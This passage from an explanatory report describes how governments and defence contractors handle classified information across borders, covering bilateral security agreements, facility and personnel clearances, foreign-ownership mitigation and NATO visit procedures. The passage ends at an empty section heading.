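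Other agreements also took months to come into force after signature. The one between Canada and Ukraine took 16 months, from December 2024 to April 2026, even though Ukraine was at war. The agreement between Britain and Hungary took almost a year (UK Government, 2026). Britain's agreement with Brazil, signed on 4 September 2025, had not come into force when the government presented it to Parliament the following January (UK Government, 2026). If a programme chooses its partners and then finds that it lacks an agreement it needs, it could therefore be delayed by a year or more, even if the negotiators finish quickly.

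### Why the number grows so fast

If each pair of countries in a group must have its own agreement, *n* countries need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Each country needs one with each of the *n* − 1 others, and the total is halved because each agreement covers two countries. Three countries need 3 agreements, five need 10 and ten need 45. If an eleventh country joins the ten, it must conclude 10 more.

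Hungary already had similar agreements with 30 other countries when its parliament debated the one with Britain, a state secretary said in The Budapest Times' *Official*. For Hungary and its 31 partners, including Britain, to all have bilateral agreements with one another, they would need 496.

Few groups need an agreement between every pair of members, because many pairs have no secrets to exchange. But a joint programme cannot avoid the agreements it does need by routing information through a partner that has agreements with everyone. Under its agreements with Japan and Ukraine, Canada may not pass either country's information to a third party without consent. It therefore needs Japan's consent to send a Japanese report to Ukraine, even though it has agreements with both.

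Even a complete set of agreements would leave a programme with inconsistent rules. Under the agreement with Ukraine, officials need the originator's written consent to copy or translate anything marked CONFIDENTIAL or above. Under the agreement with Japan, they may make the copies they need for official purposes, and cleared staff may translate documents without the originator's consent. If a Canadian team combined Japanese and Ukrainian information in one report, it would have to apply the stricter rule to the whole document or keep the two parts separate. Large programmes therefore usually agree on a common set of rules.

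### Rules for more than two countries

Governments can also replace many bilateral agreements with a single treaty. France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, Europe's main arms producers, signed a Framework Agreement in July 2000 to help defence companies work across their borders. It covers classified information as well as exports, research and security of supply. Six countries would otherwise need 15 agreements to cover every pair. The six had similar industries and a shared interest in letting companies merge, which a larger and more varied group might lack.

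Governments can also agree security provisions with international organisations. OCCAR, a European procurement body that manages joint arms programmes such as the A400M transport aircraft, has its own security rules. The UK government lets British companies bid for OCCAR's classified contracts on the same basis as NATO's, because it has agreed security provisions with both organisations. A British company seeking A400M work can therefore deal with one customer under one set of rules, even though several governments are buying the aircraft.

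The EU also has common rules for its own classified information, which its institutions and member states must protect, but these rules do not turn each member's national secrets into EU secrets. Britain's agreement with the EU therefore did not remove the need for agreements with individual members. Britain has since signed separate agreements with Hungary and Portugal. The Cabinet Office (2025) told Parliament that the Portuguese agreement would make exchanges easier "when either country chooses to do so".

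The Multinational Industrial Security Working Group includes more countries but has a more modest purpose. Its members are the national officials responsible for industrial security in Australia, Austria, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland and every NATO country except Iceland, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International bilateral security instruments*. The European Commission, OCCAR and three other bodies attend as observers. The group draws up common templates and procedures so that officials in Singapore and Norway, for instance, can ask for the same details in the same order.

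The group's 38 member countries form 703 possible pairs. Common forms reduce the paperwork for all of them, including pairs that have only a project agreement, and officials can adopt a form without waiting for a parliament to ratify it. But a form does not create a legal obligation to protect information. If Singapore and Norway had no security agreement, neither government would be bound to protect what the other sent, even if their officials filled in the group's form correctly.

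## How is a company or laboratory cleared, and what if its owners are foreign?

Each company or laboratory needs its own facility clearance from the country where its site is located, even if a security agreement between two governments covers the classified information it will work on. Officials there must assess an organisation whose owners, managers or premises may change during the contract.

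NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015) sets the rules for NATO contracts. Any facility, including a factory, office, laboratory or university, needs a clearance for work at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above. NATO issued this fifth revision of the directive in May 2015 and corrected it within days, according to its *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (2015). It appears to be the latest version, and DKSI, Bulgaria's security authority, lists no later one.

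### What officials check

Suppose a NATO agency wants a Belgian company to build a radar component classified NATO SECRET. The agency sends a standard form to Belgium's national security authority, asking whether the company's site is cleared. The authority should reply within five working days, or three in urgent cases. If the site has no clearance, the agency can use the same form to ask Belgium to start clearing it. The company cannot send the form itself. The five-day target applies only to the reply, and the clearance may take far longer.

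Before granting the clearance, Belgian officials must assess at least four things:

- the company's integrity
- the personnel clearances of the owners, directors, managers and employees who need them
- any foreign ownership, control or influence, and how to limit it
- the arrangements for protecting classified information.

National law determines which owners and board members need vetting, so two allies may ask different people at similar companies to fill in questionnaires. The authority must have the legal power to inspect the site and enforce its security requirements. This is one reason the host country clears a site, even if all the work is for a foreign customer.

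Clearances also differ in what they allow. The form has separate entries for whether the site can store classified material and whether officials have accredited (formally approved) its computer systems for classified work. A consultancy whose staff read secret files only at the customer's offices may need neither. The radar company probably needs both, and a clearance without approved computers would be of little use to its designers.

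The authority must make sure it learns of later changes, such as a new controlling shareholder, a new director or a move to another building. If it withdraws the clearance, it must immediately tell the foreign authorities and NATO bodies to which it had confirmed the clearance, and the contract must allow the customer to terminate.

The facility security officer is the employee responsible for protecting classified information at the site. NATO requires the officer to hold a personnel clearance and to belong to the site's management or report directly to someone who does. For work at CONFIDENTIAL or above, the officer may be a citizen of any NATO country. The officer sets up the security procedures, briefs staff before they see classified material, carries out spot checks and makes the first enquiries into any breach.

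The officer must also report suspected espionage, changes of ownership and anything that casts doubt on a cleared colleague's reliability. This can put the officer in a difficult position, because the employer may lose a contract as a result. Direct access to management gives the officer some authority, but the company still pays the officer's salary.

### Bidding without a clearance

A company without a facility clearance can often bid for classified NATO work. The requirements for bidding depend on whether and where the company will see information classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above.

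| Classified access while bidding | Needed to bid | Needed before the contract is awarded |
|---|---|---|
| At the bidder's own site | Facility clearance | Facility clearance |
| Only at the customer's premises | Personnel clearances for those who get access | Facility clearance |
| None | No clearance | Facility clearance |

For example, a small Danish sonar company without a clearance could not receive a NATO SECRET specification at its office. If the customer kept the specification in its own reading room, the company could send two cleared engineers to study it. If the tender documents contained nothing classified, the company could write its bid with no cleared staff, though the documents should include a warning that it will need a clearance to get the contract. Losing bidders must return any classified papers within 15 working days of hearing the result.

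If the Danish company wins, the customer must request a clearance and may not award the contract until Denmark confirms that it has granted one. If Denmark finds the company ineligible, the customer must choose another supplier. The customer may not release the classified specification to an uncleared site, so if it signed first, it could be tied to a supplier that could never start work.

After consulting the national security authority, the customer may exceptionally let the company begin the NATO RESTRICTED parts of the work before it is cleared. The contract must then say that it will end if the company cannot get its clearance. RESTRICTED work is easier to start because NATO itself requires no facility clearance for it. The company can keep the papers in a locked desk and, if the customer delegates the authority, certify its own computers against NATO's minimum requirements.

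However, the exception would not help the Danish company much, because Denmark was one of nine of NATO's 28 members that required a facility clearance even for RESTRICTED work in 2015. The others were Canada, Estonia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands (for military contracts only), Slovakia, Slovenia, Turkey and the United States. A German or French company in the same position could have started the RESTRICTED work while it waited.

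The directive forbids customers from automatically excluding uncleared bidders, but its tendering rules set no period that a customer must wait for the winner to be cleared. A customer with a tight schedule therefore has a reason to prefer a company that is already cleared.

The checks are repeated down the supply chain. Before giving a subcontractor work at CONFIDENTIAL or above, the winning contractor must confirm through its own national authority that the subcontractor's site and staff meet the same requirements. If the subcontractor's country is outside NATO and has no security agreement with the alliance, a security agreement with the NATO member placing or sponsoring the contract is enough if it comes with a written assurance, given on the recipient's behalf, that the recipient will protect NATO's information to the same standard.

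### Finding a sponsor in the United States

An American company cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own. A sponsor, either a government contracting office or a contractor that is already cleared, must tell the government that the company requires access to classified information and show that the need is real. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers, lists two common reasons for rejecting a sponsorship: there is no obvious need for classified access, or the tender does not require such access before the award.

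A newcomer may therefore have to win a contract before anyone can sponsor it, so a company cannot use a speculative bid to get cleared for future work. This is similar to the last row of the NATO table.

The US rule in the eCFR requires a company to be organised under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat programme (which looks for employees who might misuse their access) must hold personnel clearances. The security officer and the insider-threat official must be US citizens. Other senior managers may not need clearances if the company formally excludes them from access to classified information.

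The company can put forward employees who need access for a bid while the government is still assessing the company, but they can't see anything classified until both decisions are favourable. The government may also grant an interim facility clearance at its discretion.

These requirements affect how foreign companies enter the US market. A British radar maker cannot get a US facility clearance for its factory in England, so it needs a US subsidiary, which is then a foreign-owned company. A joint venture can be cleared only if it is a legal entity in its own right, so an American and a British company that work together only by contract cannot get a clearance for their partnership.

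### What a foreign owner gives up

A US company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm its performance on a classified contract. The definition sets no minimum shareholding. Companies declare their foreign ties on Standard Form 328. Officials weigh these ties alongside other factors, including any record of espionage against US targets, the company's compliance with US law, any stake held by a foreign government, and the security agreements between the owner's country and the United States.

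Foreign influence can come from a lender or a customer as well as an owner. If a company depends on a loan from a foreign bank, the government may ask it to change the loan's terms or show that it could survive without the money. Officials mainly use five instruments to address influence from foreign shareholders. The table draws on the eCFR and on DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Instrument | Where it may be enough | What the foreign owner gives up |
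|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to appoint a director, such as 10% | Any access to the company's classified information |
| Security control agreement | The owner can appoint a director but does not control the company, as with a 25% stake | Access to classified information, and oversight of classified work, which passes to cleared US citizens |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | The same, and its majority on the board |
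| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Access to classified information, its votes and nearly all its say in running the company |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | The same as under a proxy agreement, and legal title to its shares |

Suppose the British radar maker buys a cleared company in Ohio. Under a special security agreement, the parent may have one or two representatives on the Ohio board. They can debate and vote on budgets and products but cannot see classified designs. The board also has three outside directors, who must be cleared US citizens with no previous ties to either company, and one or two of the Ohio company's cleared officers. Even if the parent owns every share, it therefore has at most two seats, while the other directors hold at least four.

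A proxy agreement takes away much more of the parent's control. Three cleared US citizens with no previous ties to the companies cast the parent's votes and elect the other directors. The parent cannot tell the Ohio company which radar to develop or which manager to promote. It keeps the financial benefit of ownership, and its approval is still needed for a few major decisions, such as selling a substantial part of the assets, merging the company, dissolving it or filing for bankruptcy. A voting trust works almost the same way, except that the parent also gives the trustees legal title to its shares.

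All the instruments except the board resolution require a permanent security committee of cleared board members. The committee's chair must approve the appointment or replacement of the facility security officer, which gives the officer some protection from an owner who objects to what the officer reports. The committee also reports to the government on compliance every year. According to DCSA, special security agreements, proxy agreements and voting trusts expire after five years.

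The government may also require detailed plans for everyday contact with the parent. A technology control plan may require special badges, escorts and separate work areas for foreign staff and visitors. An electronic communications plan separates the two companies' networks and covers email, telephone and video calls. The companies need another plan to share services such as payroll. The US company generally cannot occupy the same premises as its foreign parent or the parent's other subsidiaries. This rule could be a serious obstacle for a joint laboratory whose main purpose is to bring researchers from several countries into one building.

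A company that cannot or will not accept these measures may still get a limited facility clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract. The customer must say that classified access is essential, and the owner's country must normally have an industrial security agreement with the United States. Some of the managers may then be citizens of that country if its government gives security assurances for them. A foreign government can also sponsor a US subsidiary to work on that government's own secrets. For example, Britain could have the Ohio company cleared for a British classified contract without giving it access to any American files.

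### The most sensitive information

A special security agreement lets the foreign parent keep a say in the business, so the US government is more cautious about what the subsidiary may see. The subsidiary has generally needed a national interest determination, which is a finding by the responsible security agency that access is consistent with US national security interests, before it could see "proscribed information". This category covers Top Secret material, special access programmes (projects with extra limits on access), certain intelligence, communications security and atomic data.

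Other agencies may also have to agree. The Department of Energy controls atomic data, the US National Security Agency controls communications security and the Director of National Intelligence's office controls the intelligence category. If the Ohio company needs all three, each agency must agree, but the company can start using one category before the others are approved. The finding may cover a whole programme, and the company does not normally need the agencies to agree again when it renews a contract on the same terms.

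The parent can avoid the determination by accepting a proxy agreement or voting trust, neither of which limits the subsidiary's access. The parent gives up influence over the subsidiary under either arrangement, but the subsidiary gets easier access to the most sensitive work.

On 1 October 2020, Congress's exemption from the national interest determination took effect for certain companies operating under a special security agreement. It covers companies from the "national technology and industrial base", which US law defines as the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Wifcon's *Removal of National Interest Determination Requirements for Certain Entities* contains the provision and the legislators' explanation, which describes the determinations as "a particularly urgent problem" within the rules on foreign ownership.

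The Ohio company would qualify if its parents were all in these countries. It would still need the special security agreement, which requires outside directors and a security committee, and its staff would need their own clearances. An Italian or Japanese company that bought a similar business would not benefit, even though Italy and Japan are Britain's partners in the Global Combat Air Programme.

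### How long a facility clearance takes

There appears to be no official average time for getting a US facility clearance. *Getting a Facility Clearance* quotes DCSA as saying it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables". The guide traces the figures that circulate online to vendors' blogs and finds no average in budget documents or in those of DCSA and congressional auditors. Precise claims about how much these clearances delay a joint programme therefore deserve some suspicion.

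DCSA publishes deadlines for the early steps. According to the same job board's *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, DCSA expects a company to submit its forms and corporate documents by day 20 after accepting the sponsorship, and its key managers' applications and fingerprints by day 45. These deadlines do not show when the government will finish, and the company cannot receive a full clearance until the government has cleared the managers who need it.

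Paperwork is one known cause of delay. DCSA rejected more than half of sponsorship packages and 70% of the packages that companies submitted for new or upgraded facility clearances, according to agency figures reported by JD Supra, a legal news site. On average, a sponsorship package went through 1.93 cycles and a company's package 2.5, so a typical company had to correct and resubmit its papers once or twice. DCSA introduced new procedures on 1 March 2023 to reduce this rework (DCSA, *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures*, 2023), so the rates may have improved since.

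The rejections were mainly for incorrect or incomplete information, so they do not show that 70% of companies posed a security risk. Better forms or guidance could save time without lowering any standard. MITRE's *2025 FAST Study Report* (2026) includes a table of updates that industry has requested to the handbook that introduces companies to the process.

These problems are probably worst for small firms and newcomers. A ten-person sonar start-up has to fill the same security roles as a large contractor and prepare many of the same documents, but with fewer people, no experience of applying and less income from other contracts while it waits. If it needs a sponsor, it must persuade a government office or an established contractor to take on extra paperwork for a company that has never done classified work, and the contractor may see it as a future competitor.

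The published evidence does not show how large this disadvantage is. The rejection rates combine companies of all sizes and exclude firms that gave up before applying. Comparing small and large applicants from first request to final decision would be more useful than another overall average.

### Are the ownership rules worth the trouble?

The case for the rules is that a foreign owner can use its ordinary authority over a company to obtain secrets or disrupt classified work. It can dismiss a manager who refuses to share a design, move engineers to another project or order the subsidiary to join the parent's computer network. Its own government may be able to pressure it to do these things. Personnel clearances offer little protection against this, because even loyal employees may have to answer to someone in another country.

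A change of ownership can also make the original assessment out of date. The US rule therefore requires a cleared company to notify the government when it begins negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, and to submit a plan for limiting the buyer's influence. If the company negotiates in good faith, it may keep its clearance in the meantime. If it will not accept suitable measures, the government invalidates the clearance, and the company cannot bid for new classified contracts.

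Industry's complaints are mostly about how broadly officials apply the rules. The Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026) records an example from the March 2026 meeting of the committee where US officials and contractors discuss industrial security. Jane Dinkel, an industry member, said a question on the updated SF 328 about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that companies needed months of internal coordination to report irrelevant commercial arrangements. She asked DCSA to narrow the question.

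This complaint is compatible with the case for the rules. A contract to buy office software from a foreign supplier gives that supplier far less power than a controlling shareholder has, and DCSA could ask about such contracts less often without weakening any proxy agreement. The objection to outside directors and separate networks is harder to answer, because those costs come directly from limiting the owner's control. The exemption for close allies is a compromise that removes one approval but keeps the limits on control.

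A draft US rule published on 7 May 2026 would extend ownership checks to defence contractors without facility clearances if their contracts exceed $5 million, except for contracts for commercial products and services, according to the National Law Review's *Washington Tightens Scrutiny of Foreign Investment, Ownership, Control, and Influence* (2026). Companies would have to submit the SF 328 while competing for a contract, and would have 90 days after the award or the start of work to put in place any measures required to limit a foreign owner's influence. They could therefore start unclassified work before those measures were in place, while companies seeking classified contracts would still have to limit that influence first. The rule would also send more forms to DCSA, which already cannot say how long a facility clearance will take.

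## How can a citizen of one country do classified work in another?

Among NATO members, a foreign employee normally gets access to classified work because their home country vets them and vouches for them. If they have lived in the host country for at least five years, the host may be able to vet them instead. An employer can also lend a cleared employee to a site abroad or send them there on a visit, and some rules let people start work before a clearance arrives. The United States is more open to foreign visitors than to foreign employees, because only US citizens can hold a US clearance.

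Suppose a German company hires a French engineer who has lived in Germany for three years to work on a NATO SECRET radar project. Some months later, the engineer has to go to an American contractor's site for the project. The table shows the approvals involved, based on NATO's 2015 directive on industrial security, the US rule in the eCFR and guidance from DCSA.

| What the engineer wants to do | Approvals needed | Waiting time set by a rule |
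|---|---|---|
| Work on NATO SECRET files in Germany | A French clearance or assurance, which Germany requests | None |
| Visit the American site | A request for visit, which Germany sends and the United States approves | The request must arrive 21 working days ahead |
| Go on loan to the American site | Confirmation of the clearance, sent through the German authority | 21 working days if this takes the form of a request for visit |
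| Take a job there on a NATO contract | A letter from the NATO customer, a French certificate and a visit request for each site | None for the certificate |
| Take a job there and see US files | A US decision to release the information, or an export licence, and then a Limited Access Authorization | None |

The French clearance and the American authorisation, the two steps that may require a full background check, have no deadline. A project manager therefore cannot work out from the rules alone when the engineer will be able to start.

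### The home country decides first

The German company's security officer first has the engineer complete a vetting questionnaire, which goes to the responsible security authority. Germany must then obtain a clearance or a security assurance from France. German officials cannot yet grant the clearance themselves, even though they may know more about the engineer's recent life than French officials do.

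If the engineer already has a valid French clearance from an earlier job, France may only need to confirm it. Otherwise France has to vet the engineer, who has spent the past three years in Germany. NATO's minimum standards for SECRET call for enquiries covering five years, so France may ask German officials to search their records for those three. In that case, messages cross the border four times: Germany asks for the clearance, France asks for the records, Germany sends them, and France sends its decision. The industrial directive sets no deadline for any of these messages.

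If a German company needed a British engineer for a civil contract, for example, the German authority or the customer would have to send the UK government a covering letter, a form about the contract and a sheet with the engineer's details. Britain rejects forms that the company or the engineer has filled in. The engineer then has 30 days to submit the vetting questionnaire online, or the system deletes the application. Someone with a valid British clearance may be able to avoid this, because Britain can sometimes transfer a clearance to a new employer. Requests for a NATO clearance notification must go through an online portal open only to sponsor account holders, according to United Kingdom Security Vetting's *International Personnel Security Clearances*.

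If German officials learn something troubling about the engineer after work starts, such as an arrest, they must tell France immediately so that France can reconsider the clearance. If France suspends or revokes it, the German company must stop the engineer's access to anything classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above.

Late renewals are riskier for the engineer than for NATO's own staff. A NATO agency can let an employee continue on an expired clearance as long as the renewal is under way and the agency keeps reviewing the case. A contractor's employee gets at most 12 extra months, and only if the responsible authority has already begun the renewal. If France has not finished by then, the engineer loses access, even if France alone caused the delay.

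### The five-year residence rule

Germany may clear a French resident itself if German law allows it. NATO's industrial directive treats this as a fallback and sets four conditions:

- the employee has lived in Germany for at least five consecutive years
- German officials have checked their records and found nothing adverse
- the contract does not involve COSMIC TOP SECRET information
- Germany has asked France for an assurance that it knows of nothing adverse that would prevent a clearance.

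The engineer is two years short. A year's posting to Spain could make the wait longer still, because the five years must be consecutive.

The directive gives no reason for the five-year figure, but enquiries for NATO SECRET must cover at least five years, and after that time German records can cover the whole period. Enquiries for COSMIC TOP SECRET must go back at least seven years, which may be why the fallback excludes that level.

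The five-year rule helps settled residents more than people who move often. A French radar specialist, for example, might have spent four years in Italy, two in Belgium and three in Germany. None of those countries could have cleared the specialist under the rule, and France may have few records from those nine years. France must still provide the clearance or assurance, relying largely on what the other three governments tell it. Multinational programmes probably attract many people with careers like this.

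The fourth condition is also unclear, because Germany must request an assurance from France but the directive does not state whether it must wait for a reply. If it must, France can block the clearance by not replying. Otherwise, Germany could clear someone about whom France has serious concerns. A cautious authority would presumably wait, in which case the engineer would still face the delay even though the five-year rule spares France the full investigation.

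The engineer could also acquire German citizenship, which would allow Germany to vet them as one of its own nationals. Even then, the directive advises the country granting the clearance to seek assurances from a dual national's other country where appropriate, subject to its own security policy.

The rules for people from outside NATO are less clear. If the German company wanted to hire a Japanese engineer, the industrial directive would leave it to Germany to decide, under the directive on personnel security, whether the engineer was suitable for access up to NATO SECRET. But NATO's current personnel directive sets out conditions only for non-NATO citizens who work in a member's armed forces or government bodies, and refers all other cases to the alliance's main security policy. A company should therefore get its government's advice before offering such a person a job that requires access.

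### Starting before the clearance arrives

The French engineer may be able to do some work while waiting. The RESTRICTED parts of the project require no personnel clearance unless national law requires one, so the company could assign the engineer to a RESTRICTED test plan first and to the SECRET performance data later.

A provisional clearance would give the employee access to more of the project. The industrial directive lets security authorities issue one if their national law permits, and each authority sets its level and duration. The directive does not specify whether France or Germany should issue it to a French citizen in Germany. Under the personnel directive, the security authority in the applicant's home country judges whether the applicant presents any apparent risk, so the company would probably need France's help with this too.

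The directive also allows access without the normal clearance in exceptional cases, but only if waiting would threaten serious harm to a major operational objective and prioritising the application would not solve the problem. The employee must be a citizen of a NATO country, the information must be classified no higher than NATO SECRET, and its originator must agree beforehand. A late delivery to an alliance operation might qualify, but an ordinary commercial deadline probably would not.

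US citizens can receive a temporary Secret clearance, normally for up to a year, but the rule in the eCFR requires a final Secret clearance for access to NATO information. A newly hired American on this project could therefore read US SECRET files for months while waiting to see the NATO SECRET files needed for the job.

### Nationality limits in Britain and Canada

The engineer would face a similar residence rule at a British company. Under its guidance, the UK government considers vetting a contractor's non-British staff for international work only if they have lived in the UK for the past five consecutive years and the company has a NATO contract at CONFIDENTIAL or above. A French engineer who had lived in Britain for the past ten years would meet the residence test but could not use this procedure for a classified contract with Japan. For British nationals, the guidance also covers contracts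 with other partners.

These limits do not apply to Britain's own classified contracts, which have separate vetting rules. They also do not stop France from clearing the engineer, the usual course under the UK government's guide to international exchanges.

Canada controls each disclosure as well. Before a Canadian company shows Canadian or international classified information to a foreign employee, it needs approval from the industrial security authority in Public Services and Procurement Canada. The company's security officer must strictly control what the employee receives. If the French engineer moved from one radar contract to another at the same company, the engineer's clearance might still be valid, but the company would have to check whether the approval it had received covered the new information.

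The British limit can stop a company from hiring someone, whereas the Canadian one may allow the hire but leave the employee with little to do. Canada's approach is more flexible for a project that needs a foreign specialist for one defined task. It is less suitable when the specialist's needs change every week, particularly since disclosure reviews can take months.

### Visiting the American site

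When the project needs the engineer in the United States, a visit is the simplest option. Under NATO's industrial directive, the German company's security officer sends a request for visit to the German authority, which forwards it to its American counterpart. The form lists the visitor's personal details and clearance level, and the sites, dates and purpose of the visit. It has separate entries for the authority that certifies the clearance and the authority that requests the visit, so France could certify the engineer while Germany makes the request.

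Any visit that involves information at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above requires this form, and so does unescorted access to a secure area. For NATO RESTRICTED information, the security officers at the two sites usually arrange the visit between themselves. In 2015, however, about half of the members, including the United States, wanted a formal request for at least some RESTRICTED visits.

The directive lists how far in advance of a visit the host country's authority must receive the request. The table gives some of these lead times and the shorter notice required to change a request.

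| Host | Working days for a new request | Working days for a change |
|---|---|---|
| NATO agencies | 3 | 1 or 2, where the agency gives a figure |
| Denmark | 7 | 5 |
| Netherlands, Norway | 10 | 5 |
| France | 15 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 5 |
| Germany | 20 | 10 |
| United States | 21 | 5 |
| Poland, Romania | 25 | 10 |

Of the 27 members that gave a figure, 17 asked for exactly 20 working days. The figures date from 2015. DKSI, the Bulgarian authority, still lists that edition of the directive, so NATO does not appear to have replaced the table, but individual countries may have changed their practice. The table has no entries for Finland and Sweden, which joined the alliance later.

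An applicant must give 21 working days' notice, but this lead time does not guarantee an answer by the date of the visit. The period begins only when the request reaches the American authority. The German company and the German authority first need time to prepare and forward the request, and the directive sets no limit for that. The United States may also refuse the visit for reasons of national security.

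American hosts require a separate form for each site, so the German company must fill in three for a trip to a factory and two test ranges. If a site is military, the form must name the unit. The completed form is normally unclassified, so the engineer has to explain the purpose of the visit without revealing anything secret about the radar.

### Why recurring visits matter

A recurring-visit approval covers repeated trips to the same site or sites for the same purpose. It normally lasts for the whole project, although the countries may agree to review it annually if it runs for more than a year. The lead time applies only to the first trip.

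Suppose the engineer expects to visit one American site ten times over two years. The German company would have to submit ten separate requests, each with 21 working days' notice, unless it obtained a recurring approval. That would take one form, one wait and perhaps one annual review. The engineer could also travel at shorter notice if a test failed, which may matter more to the project than the saved paperwork. In any case, the directive reserves one-time requests for visits the applicant does not expect to repeat in the same calendar year.

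The company can change the dates, visitors or locations by amending the request. To add a second engineer, it would have to give the American authority five working days' notice instead of 21. But an amendment cannot turn a one-time visit into a recurring one, so a company that expects only one trip and then needs several must submit a new request.

A visit approval cannot outlast the visitor's clearance. If the engineer's French clearance expires in 18 months, the permission to visit expires then too, even if the project has two years left. The company therefore has to plan renewals and visits together.

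Emergency visits follow a faster procedure. A visit qualifies only if it cannot be arranged within the normal lead time and meets at least one further condition. For example, it may relate to an official tender, or refusing it may put a programme or a significant financial interest at risk. The German security officer first contacts someone at the American site who knows about the work and gets tentative agreement. That site's security officer alerts the American authority, and Germany then sends the usual form with a written justification. The directive sets no lead time for emergency visits and relies on the countries to understand the urgency.

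Participants in a NATO project can also agree on their own visit procedure. If the national authorities approve and their laws permit, the security officers at the two sites may arrange visits involving information classified up to NATO SECRET directly with each other. This removes most of the waiting, but the authorities must trust the companies to check clearances properly.

### Going on loan

If the American site needs the engineer every day for six months, a loan may work better than repeated visits. The engineer stays employed by the German company but works at the American contractor's site. The directive allows such loans within a NATO programme or another classified contract, to a contractor in another NATO country or to a NATO body.

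The engineer does not need a second clearance for the loan. The German company sends proof of the existing one through its national authority, as a request for visit, a clearance certificate or an attestation. If it uses a request for visit, the American lead time of 21 working days applies. The directive gives no lead time for the other two documents. Some countries ask for additional papers when a visit request is for a posting.

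This rule is confusingly worded because it covers individuals but excludes "Contractors", even though the loan is between contractors' sites. The directive defines a contractor as a company or other organisation, and treats independent consultants as contractors too. The rule therefore probably covers a company's employees but not consultants. On that reading, the engineer could go on loan as an employee of the German company but not as a self-employed adviser to it.

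A loan gives access only to NATO classified information. If the American contractor wanted to show the engineer a purely American design for the same radar, it would first need the US government's permission to release it.

### Taking a job with the American contractor

If the American contractor hires the engineer, German officials no longer vouch for the engineer as an employee of a German company. For a NATO contract, DCSA first requires a letter from the NATO customer confirming that the engineer needs access. The contractor sends DCSA the letter, proof of the engineer's French citizenship and a form with the engineer's clearance details. France then confirms the clearance to DCSA through official channels. After that, the contractor must submit a visit request for each site named in the letter and brief the engineer on NATO's rules. If the engineer moves to another NATO contract, the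 contractor needs a new letter.

The US rule requires a certificate from the employee's country of citizenship, which could cause trouble for someone who qualified under the five-year rule. If Germany had cleared the French engineer after five years' residence, NATO's industrial directive would allow the engineer to work on NATO SECRET files in Munich. But the American contractor would apparently still need a certificate from France, which might never have carried out a full investigation.

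To see US classified information, the engineer would need a Limited Access Authorization. It covers a single programme, goes no higher than Secret, and is reserved for non-citizens with urgently needed skills that no available American has. Under the eCFR, contractors must make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access.

US officials must also have found the information releasable to France, the engineer's country of citizenship, so the engineer could not use a radar file approved only for release to Germany, where they live. The authorisation excludes communications security information and anything whose release abroad the United States has prohibited, even in part. The engineer might therefore be allowed to work on the radar's antenna but not on the encryption that protects its data.

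Before DCSA grants the authorisation, the contractor must submit an approved technology control plan that sets out how it will keep the engineer away from other controlled information. DCSA does not say how long processing takes, and the engineer cannot get temporary access while waiting.

The case for these restrictions is that an employee usually sees more than a visitor. Someone who works at a site every day hears conversations, learns who is working on what and may gain access to information well beyond their task. A host can escort a visitor and prepare what to show them. The restrictions also give contractors a strong reason to look for an American first.

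However, a joint project can become less flexible if the American company hires the engineer. DCSA's guidance prohibits US contractors from assigning foreign employees outside the United States on programmes that involve access to classified information, so the company could not send its French engineer back to Munich to work on the classified part of the radar. If the engineer stayed on the German payroll, they could work on the NATO SECRET files in Munich and use a recurring-visit approval for trips to the United States. This is a good reason to avoid an American employment contract when a project needs the engineer in both countries.

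## Who decides what is secret in a joint programme?

In a NATO programme, each government classifies the information it brings in, and the participating governments together classify what the programme produces. They record these decisions in a programme security instruction, which sets the rules for classifying, sharing and protecting information, and in the classification guide inside it, which lists the sensitive parts of the programme with a level for each. The F-35 fighter programme uses the same two types of document, but there the United States has far more say than its partners over who sees the results.

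### Writing the rulebook

Suppose Germany, France and Spain develop a radar through a NATO programme office, an agency that manages the project for them. If any of the information is NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above, NATO's 2015 industrial directive requires a programme security instruction. The office drafts it with the three countries' national security authorities and technical staff. "The responsible" security authority must approve it, but the directive does not make clear whether approval from one authority is enough. All three would probably expect to approve it, because they also make the final decisions on classifying new information. The office issues the instruction and keeps it up to date until the equipment is scrapped.

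The instruction adds project-specific procedures to NATO's general rules and makes someone responsible for each. It may also set out how staff should mark and handle unclassified papers. The guide is more specific and might, for the radar, classify the antenna's dimensions as RESTRICTED and the distance at which the radar can no longer detect a small drone as SECRET.

Under the directive, the drafters have to consider the technology, how and where forces will use the equipment, what intelligence data it needs, and the prices, dates and quantities in the purchase. A delivery schedule, for example, could show an adversary when a country's new air defences will be ready.

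They also have to avoid classifying too much. The directive allows classification only for the aspects of a programme that need protection, and requires participants to lower or remove markings as soon as appropriate. Every guide entry at CONFIDENTIAL or above means more cleared staff, cleared sites and approved computers, so classifying cautiously can make a programme noticeably slower and more expensive.

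The directive recommends drafting the guide in close cooperation with industry. The participants may set up a classification board of government and programme-office representatives, with the main contractors as advisers. The contractors know the design best, but they have an interest in the outcome. A lower marking would let them hire more freely, while a higher one could keep out competitors without clearances. Governments therefore have good reason to make the final decision.

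### How the rules reach companies

Contracts make the instruction binding on companies, as they do with bilateral agreements. The programme office's main contractors receive the whole document. A subcontractor may receive only the relevant provisions, so a Spanish firm that makes the radar's cooling system need not be told how the programme protects its software.

Smaller NATO contracts do not need a full instruction. Under NATO's industrial security policy, they need at least a security aspects letter, which may be a shortened instruction with a classification checklist in place of the guide. Contracts that involve only NATO RESTRICTED information use a standard clause instead.

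National rules add further conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2023) requires British contractors to ask permission before they subcontract classified defence work or collaborate on it with other firms. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor for the F-35, includes the US government's standard security clause in its suppliers' terms, but the clause applies only to suppliers whose contracts involve access to classified information.

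### Who classifies what

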